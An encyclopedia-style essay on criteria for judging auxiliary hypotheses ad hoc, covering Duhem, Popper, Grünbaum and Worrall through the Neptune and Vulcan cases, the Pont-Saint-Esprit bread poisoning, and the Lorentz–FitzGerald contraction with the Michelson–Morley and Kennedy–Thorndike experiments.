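# Criteria for when an auxiliary hypothesis is ad hoc

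## Auxiliary hypotheses and the complaint that one is ad hoc

An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that scientists must add to a theory before it predicts anything they can observe. To predict a planet's position from Newton's law of gravitation, for example, an astronomer must also assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are and where they were at some earlier date. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in one of these added assumptions, so people who want to keep the theory can change an assumption instead. Some such changes count among the great successes of science, but critics call others *ad hoc*, Latin for "to this", which here suggests an excuse made up for the occasion.

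Philosophers have proposed several criteria for distinguishing ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses from legitimate ones. According to Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, interest in the question was highest from the late 1950s to the 1980s, because Karl Popper had argued that science advances by refuting theories, and nobody can refute a theory that its supporters can always patch. The complaint is also common outside physics. Philosophers make it about one another's solutions to paradoxes, and it comes up in arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet, where it can be hard to say what the theory originally predicted.

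### The Duhem problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, gave the classic account of why a failed prediction leaves this choice open. Let T be the core theory, which its defenders want to keep, A the auxiliary hypotheses, of which there are usually many, and E an observation. The argument is as follows.

1. T and A together imply that E will not occur.
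2. Observers find E.
3. Therefore T and A are not both true.

If a theory T and an auxiliary hypothesis A together rule out E, observing E shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. E is an anomaly for the pair. A defender of T may replace A with a new auxiliary, A', chosen so that T and A' no longer rule out E, and this breaks no rule of logic.

Duhem's example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that in polarised light (light whose vibrations keep to one direction) the vibration is parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener deduced that a beam reflected from glass, on meeting the incoming beam in a certain arrangement, should produce alternating dark and light bands. He saw no such bands in his experiment and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the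 vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim and accept Wiener's result by taking brightness to measure the average potential energy instead. Here T is Neumann's claim, A the kinetic measure of brightness and A' the potential one.

Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory is like a doctor, who has to infer the diseased organ from the state of the whole body. The physicist cannot examine each hypothesis separately, as a watchmaker can examine each wheel of a stopped watch. The literature often calls this difficulty the Duhem–Quine thesis, joining it to a related claim by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, though Gillies treats the two as different theses. Only Duhem's is relevant here.

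Duhem described how physicists choose what to revise when an experiment contradicts their theory. If sensitive instruments show that a falling weight accelerates unevenly, while mechanics requires constant acceleration in free fall, a physicist could rewrite mechanics but in practice blames air resistance. Duhem thought this was right, because rewriting mechanics would bring down a vast system that represents many experimental laws, and because such corrections have often worked before. But the habit can mislead. For a long time physicists attributed the diffraction effects that Grimaldi had observed to some cause of error, because they took it as settled that light travels in straight lines. Optics advanced when they gave up that assumption.

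Duhem held that a physicist tells which situation he is in by "good sense", a judgement that goes beyond logic. A physicist may show poor judgement by overturning a large and harmonious theory when a slight correction would have done, or by making one repair after another to a badly flawed theory. Duhem's example of the second was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of projectiles by adding correction upon correction. That theory required light to travel faster in water than in air, and Biot stopped defending it when Léon Foucault found that light travels slower in water. Logic did not compel him to stop, since he could have altered some other assumption about how matter acts on the projectiles, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

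Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that it does not reach everyone at the same time, so that in a long quarrel each camp claims to have it. That is an awkward place to stop. Biot's critics had a complaint about his repairs, and one would like to know what it was, in terms that Biot could have checked for himself. A criterion of ad hocness is an attempt to supply such terms. (Another approach gives T and A probabilities and calculates how the blame divides between them.)

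### Two planets and a loaf of bread

Two pairs of repairs are useful for testing any such criterion. The repairs in the first pair look alike but fared very differently. Those in the second address the same anomaly, but only one seems respectable.

Astronomers had tables of Uranus's expected positions, but the planet began to depart from them (MacTutor, *Mathematical discovery of planets*). Worrall (2003) sets out the logic of the case in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*. T is Newton's laws of motion together with universal gravitation, A is the assumption that there are seven planets, of which Uranus is the farthest from the Sun, and E is Uranus's actual path. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France, working independently, kept T and replaced A with A', the assumption that an eighth planet lay beyond Uranus and disturbed its motion. Because A' contradicts A, this was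 strictly a replacement, though people often speak of adding a hypothesis to a theory. Adams and Le Verrier also kept other assumptions, such as that no force other than gravity appreciably affects the planets.

Adams and Le Verrier also calculated where the new planet should be, and their answers agreed to within half a degree, according to the magazine Astronomy (2002). Le Verrier sent his predicted position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On the night of 23 September 1846, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of that position. The search took under an hour, according to the American Physical Society (APS).

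Le Verrier then met a similar problem with Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, a motion called precession, and it did so faster than Newton's theory and the known planets could explain. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. According to Gershman (2019), Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed, and many astronomers reported seeing it. Vulcan does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the extra precession without an additional planet, so this time the error was in T.

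Before anyone had searched for either planet, the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses shared the same core theory, the same author and the same kind of A'. Gershman calls Vulcan an ad hoc hypothesis and says that the same methodology produced both hypotheses. If so, it is hard to see what defect Vulcan had in advance that Neptune lacked. One may conclude that Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis that happened to be false, or look for a difference in what astronomers already knew about the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. The reported sightings complicate the comparison further, because for a while Vulcan appeared to have evidence in its favour besides Mercury's motion.

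The other pair concerns the theory that all bread nourishes, a toy example that philosophers have long used and that Smid develops in detail. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Time's *St. Anthony's Fire* reported that the doctors' first clue was that every patient had eaten bread from the same baker's shop. By 30 August, according to *Poisoning in France*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, government health officials had confirmed the cause as ergot, a fungus that infects rye and poisons those who eat it.

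The case fits the notation if T is the claim that bread nourishes unless something interferes, A the assumption that nothing interfered with this bread, and E the poisoning. (Smid writes the repairs as restrictions on the general claim itself, which makes no difference here.) Two replacements for A suggest themselves:

- The exemption: all bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951.
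- The ergot diagnosis: all bread nourishes, except bread that contains ergot, and the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit contained ergot.

Both remove the contradiction. Nearly everyone finds the exemption suspicious and the diagnosis much better, and the criteria differ mainly over why. A repair's truth doesn't determine whether it is ad hoc. Smid points out that the exemption is true, since that bread did fail to nourish and any acceptable repair has to allow for it, whereas the ergot diagnosis may be wrong. Discover describes the case as unsolved and notes that some people, including Albert Hofmann, the inventor of LSD, have blamed mercury-containing pesticides or a flour-bleaching chemical.

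### The neutral and the pejorative sense

Some of the confusion over the term "ad hoc" arises because it has two uses. In the neutral sense, a hypothesis is ad hoc if it was introduced to deal with one particular problem. In the pejorative sense, the term means that the hypothesis has a defect, which the criteria are meant to identify. Smid analyses only the pejorative use, and from here on "ad hoc" without qualification also has that sense.

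A hypothesis is not defective merely because it was introduced to save a theory in trouble. The standard example is Neptune, which Adams and Le Verrier proposed only because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Worrall accepts that this makes the hypothesis ad hoc in the plain sense, but sees nothing wrong with devising a hypothesis to solve a particular problem. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* concludes that if Neptune was not ad hoc in the bad sense, then being introduced to save a theory from refutation cannot be enough to make a hypothesis ad hoc in that sense.

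For this premise, Schindler and Smid both rely on the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, who found no evidence that astronomers of the time thought the postulate ad hoc. One remark from before the discovery supports them. On 29 June 1846 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, told a meeting at Greenwich that there was an "extreme probability" of finding the planet soon if one observatory would search for it with its telescopes. Airy was only one astronomer, and he had just seen how closely the two calculations agreed, but he was plainly not treating the planet as an excuse. Some philosophers still maintain that the hypothesis was ad hoc until Galle saw the planet. Their objection does not defeat the argument about origins, because Galle's observation did not change Adams and Le Verrier's reason for proposing the planet. If the observation stopped the hypothesis from being ad hoc, the charge must have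 been about something other than that reason.

### What an account of ad hocness has to do

Schindler asks two things of any account of ad hocness. It has to respect the way scientists use the term, which philosophers usually establish from historical cases. We can call this the descriptive demand. It also has to meet what we can call the epistemic demand, which is to explain why a reasonable person should believe an ad hoc hypothesis less, or be slower to accept a theory that depends on it. An account that met only the epistemic demand might describe a real fault, but we would have little reason to think it was the fault physicists were complaining about. If an account met only the descriptive demand, we would know when scientists say "ad hoc" but not whether that is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Schindler adds that history alone is not enough, because scientists tend to make these judgements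 without stating their grounds.

The bread example complicates the epistemic demand. The exemption, taken only as a statement about one village's bread, is as certain as anything in the story. The ergot diagnosis claims more, so it is more likely to be false. If the ad hoc repair still deserves less belief, that must be true of something larger than the exemption, most plausibly the repaired theory as a whole. That theory, "all bread nourishes, except in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951", implies that an ergot-ridden loaf from the next village would have been nourishing.

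The two demands can also conflict. The historian Gerald Holton noticed that when physicists call something ad hoc, they tend to use words like "artificial" and "contrived", and that their verdicts vary from person to person and over time. The philosopher J. C. Hunt later argued that ad hocness is largely subjective and has no bearing on belief. Such an account fits usage closely but gives up the epistemic demand. Schindler replies that scientists plainly do regard ad hoc hypotheses as worse, that without some such constraint they could patch any theory at will, and that where their verdicts conflict, some may be mistaken. But if some verdicts count as mistakes, a mismatch with usage no longer refutes an account by itself, and we need a way to decide which verdicts to discount that doesn't already assume the account under test.

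The Higgs mechanism, the part of the standard model that gives particles their mass, is a harder case because physicists use "ad hoc" fairly consistently. They had called the mechanism ad hoc on several grounds, one being that the particle masses have to be put into the theory by hand. After experimenters found the Higgs particle, Simon Friederich and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc, since it now had evidence of its own. But they also reported that most physicists were ready to accept the mechanism as real and still did not think the old criticisms were unfounded. Schindler agrees with the physicists that the mechanism is still ad hoc, because none of the original grounds for complaint had gone away. If so, a hypothesis can be ad hoc even when everyone has good reason to believe it. Schindler therefore applies the rule against ad hoc hypotheses only when other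 things are equal, so scientists should still accept one that fits the facts if they have nothing better. That is reasonable, but it makes the complaint that a hypothesis is ad hoc a weaker reason not to believe it.

The Neptune hypothesis raises the opposite problem. It makes epistemic sense to call a hypothesis ad hoc until it has evidence besides the anomaly, since until then it has passed no other test. But by that criterion, the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc in the summer of 1846, even though Airy thought it extremely likely to succeed.

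## Popper: can the new hypothesis be tested independently?

Most later discussion starts from Karl Popper's criterion. In its simplest version, the criterion is that a new auxiliary hypothesis is ad hoc if its only testable consequence is the anomaly that prompted it. Popper arrived at it while arguing with the conventionalists, who regarded the laws of nature as human inventions that no observation can refute. On their view, we call a clock accurate only if it agrees with the laws of mechanics, so no clock can show that those laws are false.

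Popper thought this position consistent and did not expect anyone to find a contradiction in it. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he lists four ways in which a conventionalist can protect a theory from any result at all:

- Introduce an ad hoc hypothesis.
- Change the definitions that tie the theory's terms to observable things.
- Dismiss the observation as unscientific or badly supported, or call the experimenter a liar.
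- Dismiss the theoretician. Hugo Dingler, a German conventionalist, believed that someone would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation, so he could put down any doubts to a lack of insight.

Popper called these moves conventionalist stratagems. They break no rule of logic, so he proposed that scientists decide not to use them and gave rules for keeping to that decision. Scientists who change a definition must examine the system again as though it were new. If others can repeat an experiment, scientists must either accept its result or produce a counter-experiment. They may ignore a bare promise that someone will find the right derivation later.

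Popper's rule is that a new auxiliary hypothesis must not lower the falsifiability of the system it is added to, and should raise it. He defined falsifiability using statements about particular observable events, such as that a planet was in a certain part of the sky on a certain night. The statements that contradict a theory, whether true or not, are its potential falsifiers, and a theory is falsifiable if it has any. The more such statements a theory rules out, the more it tells us about the world.

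Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis was Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can share the same state. His bad example was the contraction hypothesis, FitzGerald and Lorentz's proposal that bodies moving through the ether shorten, though he later conceded that it did have independent consequences. He made an exception for harmless assumptions about single events, such as that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

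### Explanations that are almost circular

In a later essay, "The Aim of Science", Popper approached the matter through explanation. Bamford (1989) quotes the essay at length and criticises it in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*. Popper begins with a statement offered as an explanation of itself. It may be true, and the fact to be explained certainly follows from it, but it is useless as an explanation because it is circular.

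Popper then imagines someone who asks why the sea is rough and is told that the god Neptune is angry. When the questioner asks for evidence of this, the other person points to the rough sea. Popper calls this explanation almost circular, or ad hoc, and treats full circularity as the extreme case. An explanation is not ad hoc if it meets the requirement of independent testability, which means that it has a variety of testable consequences, especially ones that differ from what it explains.

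To apply Popper's test, one needs a description of the anomaly E, a statement of the hypothesis exact enough to derive observations from, and any background assumptions that the derivation uses. One then looks for an observable consequence other than E. Nobody needs to have checked that consequence, so one can reach a verdict as soon as someone proposes the hypothesis.

Bamford denies that the conversation about the sea is circular. The speaker uses the rough sea as evidence of the god's anger and the anger to explain the rough sea. He does not use the anger as evidence that the sea is rough, since both people can see that it is. Good explanations often have the same structure. If there is broken china all over the kitchen because Narelle lost her temper, the china may be our only evidence that she did. A truly circular explanation fails even when we know it is true. We may know that the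 sea is rough, but "the sea is rough" does not explain why it isn't smooth.

He also thinks that Popper's followers confuse a person's intentions with the logic of the hypothesis. Suppose a friend is late and I guess her car has broken down. I may be trying to explain only her lateness, but the guess would also explain the grease on her sleeve. A hypothesis that implies E has no further testable consequences only if it is equivalent to E (setting aside any untestable additions), and few proposals are. Even the hypothesis of the angry god rules something out, since the god can't be angry and calm at once and so the sea can't be partly rough and partly smooth. The speaker in Popper's example has no other evidence of the god's anger, which is a fault, but the requirement is only that the hypothesis have other testable consequences.

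### Neptune and the bread again

The hypothesis of Adams and Le Verrier passes Popper's test easily. Besides explaining the path of Uranus, it implied that astronomers would find a planet of roughly a certain mass in a certain place. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, adds that the planet should disturb the orbits of other planets and the Sun's motion around the solar system's centre of mass. These predictions followed from the hypothesis before Galle looked through his telescope, so it was already legitimate by this test in the summer of 1846, when Airy was urging a search. The Vulcan hypothesis also passes. A planet inside Mercury's orbit should be visible near the Sun during an eclipse, and Worrall reports that astronomers looked for one there without success. By Popper's test, Vulcan was therefore a legitimate hypothesis that turned out to be false.

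The older rule, that the repair should raise falsifiability, is harder to apply. The philosopher Alan Musgrave noticed that adding Neptune did not make the system more falsifiable, because the old system implied that nobody would find a new planet at the calculated position. He therefore weakened the rule, so that a repair need only avoid lowering falsifiability. Bamford's slight correction is that the old system ruled out only an unknown planet large or near enough to disturb Uranus noticeably. Even so, "seven planets" and "eight planets" are equally definite answers to one question.

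Popper maintained that the content had increased, since the new system was the original theory plus a testable auxiliary hypothesis. But the hypothesis of an eighth planet replaced an assumption of the old system, so Popper could not count it as a pure addition.

Exempting the bad batch of bread seems to clearly fail Popper's criterion. The philosopher Alan Chalmers, whom Bamford quotes, argues that every test of "all bread nourishes, except that batch" is also a test of "all bread nourishes", while eating the bad batch tests only the original claim. The modified theory is therefore less falsifiable than the original. By contrast, investigators could test the ergot diagnosis by checking the village's bread for ergot.

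Bamford objects that the exemption hardly lowers testability. The theory no longer covers one batch, out of all the bread that anyone will ever bake. Besides, people adopt the exemption only because they already believe that the batch was bad. If we include that belief in what they now hold, they still make a prediction about every batch. They have replaced a false prediction about one batch with a true one and left the rest unchanged. Schindler also finds it implausible that the exemption makes the theory less testable.

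The comparison with the ergot diagnosis is even more awkward for Popper. "All bread without ergot nourishes" does not cover any infected loaf, so a poisonous, infected loaf from another village would refute the exempted theory but not this one. If we compare only the general claims, then, the good repair lowers falsifiability more than the bad one does.

Bamford finds the same pattern in Hooke's law, which says that the stretching of a material is proportional to the force on it. Early in the nineteenth century, people discovered that the law fails above a certain stress and that repeated loading can break a part at a stress it once bore safely. Restricting the law made it rule out less, yet this was progress. A defender of Popper can answer that people also learned new things, such as how breaking stress falls with repeated loading, and that the ergot diagnosis likewise includes a new claim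 about the village's bread. That seems right, but it means that a repair counts as progress because of its new consequences, and that the falsifiability of the old generalisation is a poor guide to progress.

By Popper's own account, the exemption also probably doesn't rescue the theory from anything. He held that a few stray observations do not falsify a theory and that scientists should wait for a reproducible effect that contradicts it. One poisoning in one village is a stray event until somebody identifies the cause. If the cause was ergot, the reproducible effect is that ergot in bread makes people ill, and anyone who knows that doesn't need the exemption. For Bamford, the exemption's real fault is that it treats a place and a date as if they affected whether bread nourishes.

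Popper's test also doesn't meet the epistemic demand that an account explain why we ought to believe ad hoc hypotheses less. Other things being equal, a theory with more content is more likely to be false. Popper accepted this and thought it an advantage, because scientists would learn something by refuting the theory. His test may therefore help scientists decide which hypotheses are worth investigating, but it gives no direct reason to think an ad hoc hypothesis false.

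### The conjunction problem

An ad hoc hypothesis can easily pass the test if someone adds an unrelated testable claim to it. Votsis imagines someone who explains lightning by claiming that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry, and lights up the sky with thunderbolts whenever he is. Suppose we agree that this is ad hoc. The person then adds that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. The enlarged hypothesis has testable content that is true and has nothing to do with lightning, but it explains lightning no better than before.

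A hypothesis can have extra testable content and still be ad hoc. Votsis concludes that such content is at best necessary for a hypothesis not to be ad hoc, and notes Grünbaum's observation that Popper sometimes treated it as sufficient and sometimes as both necessary and sufficient. Bamford gives the example "The sea is rough and Homer liked it." One could check separately whether Homer liked the sea, but the hypothesis is a hopeless explanation of why the sea isn't smooth.

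One could reply that only the parts of a hypothesis needed to derive E should count. This excludes the law of free fall, because the lightning follows without it. The Neptune hypothesis still passes, because Adams and Le Verrier needed the planet's mass and position to account for Uranus, and Galle relied on the same mass and position to know where to look. The reply works in both cases, but it depends on how hypotheses are divided into parts, and the same content can be written as two sentences or as one. A defender could, for example, attribute both the lightning and the falling bodies to a single decree of Zeus. Votsis responds by measuring how far the parts of a hypothesis bear on one another, which brings in coherence as well as testability.

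### Grünbaum's proof

Popper's rule also assumes that we can tell when one system has more content than another. In three articles published in 1976, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Popper had never given this comparison a workable meaning. Worrall agrees, and counts six definitions of content in Popper's work, five of which compare theories without assigning them numbers.

The most natural of these identifies a theory's content with its consequence class, the set of all statements that follow logically from it. Let S be the old system, T and A, and let S′ be the new one, T and A′. Write C(S) and C(S′) for their consequence classes. Counting the members is no help, since both sets are infinite and of the same size. But S′ could have more content in the sense that everything in C(S) is also in C(S′), and C(S′) contains something else as well. Grünbaum showed that this cannot happen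 when A′ contradicts A:

1. Since A′ contradicts A, S′ implies that S is false.
2. Suppose that everything in C(S) is also in C(S′).
3. S follows from itself, so S is in C(S), and therefore also in C(S′).
4. S′ then implies both that S is true and that S is false, so S′ contradicts itself.
5. But S′ is supposed to be consistent. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false.

The same argument works with S and S′ exchanged. Neither class contains the other, so neither system has more content, and we can't say they have equal content either. In the Neptune case, "there are exactly seven planets" follows only from the old system, and "there are exactly eight" follows only from the new one.

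The argument also applies to repairs that don't contradict A. The old system, S, implies that E will not occur. A successful repair must remove that implication, so at least one statement follows from S but not from S′. By this definition, no repair that removes an anomaly can increase content.

"All bread nourishes" implies both that all bread outside one batch nourishes and that all bread without ergot does. The exemption for that batch and the ergot repair, taken as general claims, therefore both have strictly less content than the original. If we add to each the fact that the village's bread was poisonous, their content can no longer be compared with the original's. With or without this addition, the definition classifies the good repair (ergot) and the bad one (the exemption) the same way.

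Three of Popper's other definitions fail for almost the same reason:

- A theory's informative content is the set of statements that contradict it. S′ belongs to the informative content of S but not to its own, and S belongs to that of S′ but not to its own.
- Its empirical content is the set of observation statements that contradict it, in other words its potential falsifiers. The old system rules out the path that Uranus actually took, and the new system rules out the path that astronomers had originally predicted.
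- Its problem content is the set of questions one gets by putting a question mark after each of its consequences. There is one question for each consequence, so the difficulty is the same as before.

Popper also suggested comparing the sets of questions that one can answer from each theory. This looks more promising, because one can answer the same question from two incompatible theories, with yes from one and no from the other. Worrall reports that Grünbaum thought it at best unclear whether this would work when an auxiliary hypothesis changes.

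Bamford describes an objection that derives from the philosopher David Miller. In it, we know that one penguin has a dark front and a dark back, and we know only that another has a light front. We seem to know more about the dark penguin, since we can answer questions about its back. But if we are asked whether each penguin has a light front or a light head, we can answer yes for the light-fronted one and can't answer for the dark one, because its front isn't light and we know nothing about its head. So here too, neither set of answerable questions includes the other.

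Popper's remaining definition is numerical. The content of a theory is one minus its probability, ct(S) = 1 − P(S), so any two theories are comparable. But Popper also held that every universal theory has probability zero, so any system that includes Newton's law of gravitation has a content of exactly 1, with or without Neptune, and so does Einstein's theory. If we give up the claim about zero probabilities, the numbers can differ, but the conjunction problem returns. The story about Zeus combined with the law of free fall is less probable than the story alone, unless the law was already certain given the story, and so has more content.

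### Worrall's repair

Worrall, in an unpublished conference paper, accepts the proof but does not think that talk of increasing content is simply a mistake. He begins with changes of core theory. Newton's theory seems to contain much more than Galileo's law of falling bodies, although the two are inconsistent. According to Galileo, a falling body has constant acceleration. According to Newton its acceleration is

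a = GM/r²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance to the Earth's centre. As the body falls, r decreases and the acceleration grows. But the Earth's radius is so much greater than the height of any tower that nobody could observe the change. For a fall from the Tower of Pisa, some 56 metres high, it is about two parts in 100,000.

Galileo's law does not follow from Newton's theory, then, but a replacement does, and no observer can distinguish the two in ordinary falls. Worrall compares Newton's theory with this replacement. Newton's theory has all the consequences of the replacement and many others, so the subset relation holds after all. It holds in only one direction, because no near-equivalent of Newton's theory follows from Galileo's law. Worrall treats the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's similarly. Fresnel thought that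 light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Maxwell's mature theory has no such ether, but Fresnel's equations also follow from it, with a different interpretation.

The repair helps much less when an auxiliary changes. One could find near-equivalents in the new system, which includes Neptune, for most of the old predictions about the other planets. But the old system also implied that no eighth planet was disturbing Uranus, and nothing close to that follows from the new one. Worrall therefore gives up overall content as the standard for auxiliaries. He thinks the increase in 1846 was in correct observational content. The new system had at least one true observable consequence that the old system lacked, and that consequence was not among the data Adams and Le Verrier had used to construct the hypothesis.

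He adds the condition about data because of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a huge comet, which later became the planet Venus, had passed close to the Earth and caused disasters such as the fall of the walls of Jericho. Some cultures that kept good records at the time had recorded no such disasters, and Velikovsky proposed that they had suffered from collective amnesia. His revised theory correctly predicts that these cultures left no records of the disasters, which his original theory did not predict. But the prediction doesn't count, because the absence of records was his only reason for saying that those cultures had amnesia.

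This standard handles Velikovsky's case well and, unlike Popper's test, separates Neptune from Vulcan, but only after astronomers have looked. The Neptune hypothesis had not yet met it in the summer of 1846, when nobody had seen the planet. The standard also leaves the conjunction problem unsolved, since one can still attach an unrelated truth to a bad repair and count it as a correct new consequence. Worrall acknowledges that his account needs more detailed analysis and cites a 2002 paper that begins it.

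He concludes that Popper was wrong to look for a line between legitimate and illegitimate repairs, and that the better question is how much extra support a repair brings to the whole system. His example is the epicycle, the small circle that ancient astronomers such as Ptolemy added to a planet's orbit to explain why Mars periodically seems to stop and move backwards. The epicycle passes Popper's test, although many writers use it as the model of an ad hoc device, because it also implies that Mars is brightest in the middle of its backward motion if planets look brighter when they are closer. Mars is in fact brightest then.

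Worrall still thinks that Copernicus's theory gains more support from these facts. Ptolemaic astronomers had to fit the epicycle to the backward motion, so they could count only the brightness as support for the epicycle. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun and the Earth sometimes overtakes Mars, both effects follow without fitting. Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar also moved away from judging each repair by itself and treated excess content as a property of a whole series of theories.

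## The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction as a test case

Popper's example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis was the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all space, and the contraction hypothesis protected one theory of the ether from an experiment that seemed to refute it. Physicists disliked the hypothesis too, and several recorded why, so we can compare Popper's criterion with the complaints of people who used the term "ad hoc".

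The theory in trouble was Augustin Fresnel's, which held that the ether is at rest, except that transparent bodies partly carry along the ether inside them. This explained aberration, a small shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion. It also explained why the shift stays the same when an astronomer fills the telescope with water. But if Fresnel was right, the Earth moves through the ether at about 30 kilometres per second as it orbits the Sun, and a sensitive enough instrument should detect this motion.

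### The experiment of 1887

Michelson and Morley describe an instrument that splits a beam of light in two with a half-reflecting glass plate in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*. One half travels along an arm that points in the direction of the Earth's motion, and the other along an arm at right angles to it. Mirrors send both halves back to the plate, where they combine to produce fringes, a pattern of light and dark bands. The position of the fringes depends on the difference between the two travel times.

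Let c be the speed of light in the ether, v the Earth's speed through it and L the length of each arm. The prediction follows in four steps.

1. Along the motion, light gains on the far mirror at a speed of c − v and meets the returning plate at c + v. The round trip takes L/(c − v) + L/(c + v), which equals (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²).
2. Across the motion, the mirror moves sideways while the light is on its way, so the light follows a slanted path. If the round trip takes a time t, Pythagoras's theorem gives (ct/2)² = L² + (vt/2)², and so t = (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²).
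3. The first time is longer. Since v is only a ten-thousandth of c, the difference is very nearly (L/c)(v²/c²).
4. Turning the instrument through a right angle makes the arms change places, so the difference reverses. If λ is the wavelength of the light, the fringes should move by 2Lv²/(λc²) of the distance between them.

The arms of Michelson and Morley's interferometer had an effective length of about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. They expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, because v²/c² is one part in 100 million, where v is the Earth's orbital speed and c is the speed of light.

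Michelson had tried a smaller version in 1881. He overlooked the slanted path of the light that travels across the direction of motion, so he expected an effect twice as large as the theory implies. The correct figure for that instrument was 0.04 of a fringe, barely more than the experimental error, so his failure to find a shift proved little. For the new attempt, he and Morley mounted the mirrors on a block of stone a metre and a half square and floated it in a trough of mercury. They reflected the light back and forth to make its path about ten times as long as before. The stone turned once every six minutes while the observer read the position of the fringes at sixteen marks around the trough. They took readings near noon and near six in the evening on several days in July.

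The shift Michelson and Morley found was certainly less than a twentieth of what they expected, and probably less than a fortieth. Since the shift varies with the square of the speed, the Earth's speed through the ether was probably below a sixth of its orbital speed. They noted that the Sun also moves through space, and that its motion might have happened to cancel most of the Earth's during the week of the experiment. They thought this very unlikely, and proposed to repeat the experiment every three months, when the Earth would be heading in a different direction. Popper would not object to this explanation, because repeating the experiment would test it.

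In the notation used so far, T is the theory that light is a wave in an ether at rest, A is the assumption that a solid body keeps its length when it moves, and E is the missing shift. Michelson and Morley blamed T and concluded that they had refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration. The obvious alternative was George Stokes's suggestion that the ether near the ground moves with the Earth. This would explain the missing shift, but Lorentz had shown that the conditions Stokes needed to explain aberration contradict each other. So there was some reason to look for the fault in A.

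### Shortening the arm

The Irish physicist George FitzGerald proposed in 1889 that motion through the ether changes the dimensions of solid bodies, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had the same idea independently a few years later. Suppose that a body moving at speed v shortens in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), and that its width stays the same. The arm along the motion then has the length L√(1 − v²/c²). If we put this into the first step, the round trip takes

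(2L/c)·√(1 − v²/c²)/(1 − v²/c²) = (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²)

which is the time the light takes along the other arm. The two times are equal at every speed, so turning the instrument does nothing to the fringes.

At 30 kilometres per second, an 11-metre arm shortens by about 55 millionths of a millimetre, a tenth of a wavelength of yellow light. Nobody could measure this with a ruler, because a ruler laid along the arm would shorten in the same proportion. Understandably, people took the hypothesis for an excuse, since the contraction is exactly the size needed to make the motion undetectable and seems to be undetectable itself.

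### What happens if the arms are unequal

The simplest further consequence of the hypothesis is that the Michelson–Morley experiment should detect no motion wherever it is performed. Michelson and Morley had wondered whether the Earth's motion might be detectable on top of an isolated mountain, and in 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller announced that he had detected it on Mount Wilson in California. If he was right, light did not always take equal times to travel equal arms, and the hypothesis of an exact contraction was false. Robert Shankland and colleagues offered an explanation of Miller's data in 1954, which most physicists accept, according to *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction* (Giovanelli 2017).

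Still, repeating the experiment on a mountain is a modest kind of independent test. A better one comes from making the arms unequal. Let L1 be the length of the arm along the motion and L2 the length of the other, both as measured at rest. With the contraction, the round trips take (2L1/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) and (2L2/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), and the difference between them is

2(L1 − L2)/(c·√(1 − v²/c²)).

The difference between the two travel times is zero at any speed when the arms are equal, and grows with v when they are unequal. Turning the instrument still doesn't shift the fringes, since both times contain the same factor whichever arm points forward. But the fringes should move if the instrument's speed through the ether changes.

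The change in speed comes from the Earth's rotation, which carries a laboratory alternately with and against the planet's orbital motion. According to *Kennedy-Thorndike Experiment*, a set of university lecture notes, a point on the equator rotates at 465 metres per second, so its total speed varies by about 3 per cent during a day. The notes describe the resulting effect as easily measurable, which seems optimistic. By the formula above, if the ether is at rest relative to the Sun, the fringes should move by about a thousandth of their spacing for each metre of difference in arm length. Michelson and Morley had been looking for a shift several hundred times as large.

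The American physicist Roy Kennedy suggested the experiment in 1922, according to a thesis by his later collaborator Edward Thorndike (1930). Thorndike showed that the fringes should move according to a theory with an ether at rest, a contraction and a single time for all observers. He used this theory only to learn what to expect if Einstein was wrong. He wanted to test the equation by which special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, relates the times that observers in relative motion assign to the same events. He thought that the Michelson–Morley experiment had already established the corresponding equation for lengths.

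Kennedy and Thorndike had the same purpose in *Experimental Establishment of the Relativity of Time* (1932). They pointed out that one could explain all the fundamental experiments behind special relativity without giving up absolute time, and set out to test time directly. They split light of a single colour into two beams, which interfered after travelling paths of different lengths. The difference between the beams' travel times did not vary.

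This result refutes the contraction hypothesis if clocks keep the same time however fast they move. A defender of the ether can change that assumption too, and suppose that every process in a moving body, including the vibration of the atoms that emit the light, slows down by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). The position of the fringes depends on the time difference multiplied by the frequency of the light. The slower frequency contributes a factor √(1 − v²/c²) that cancels the one in the formula, so the fringes stay where they are at any speed.

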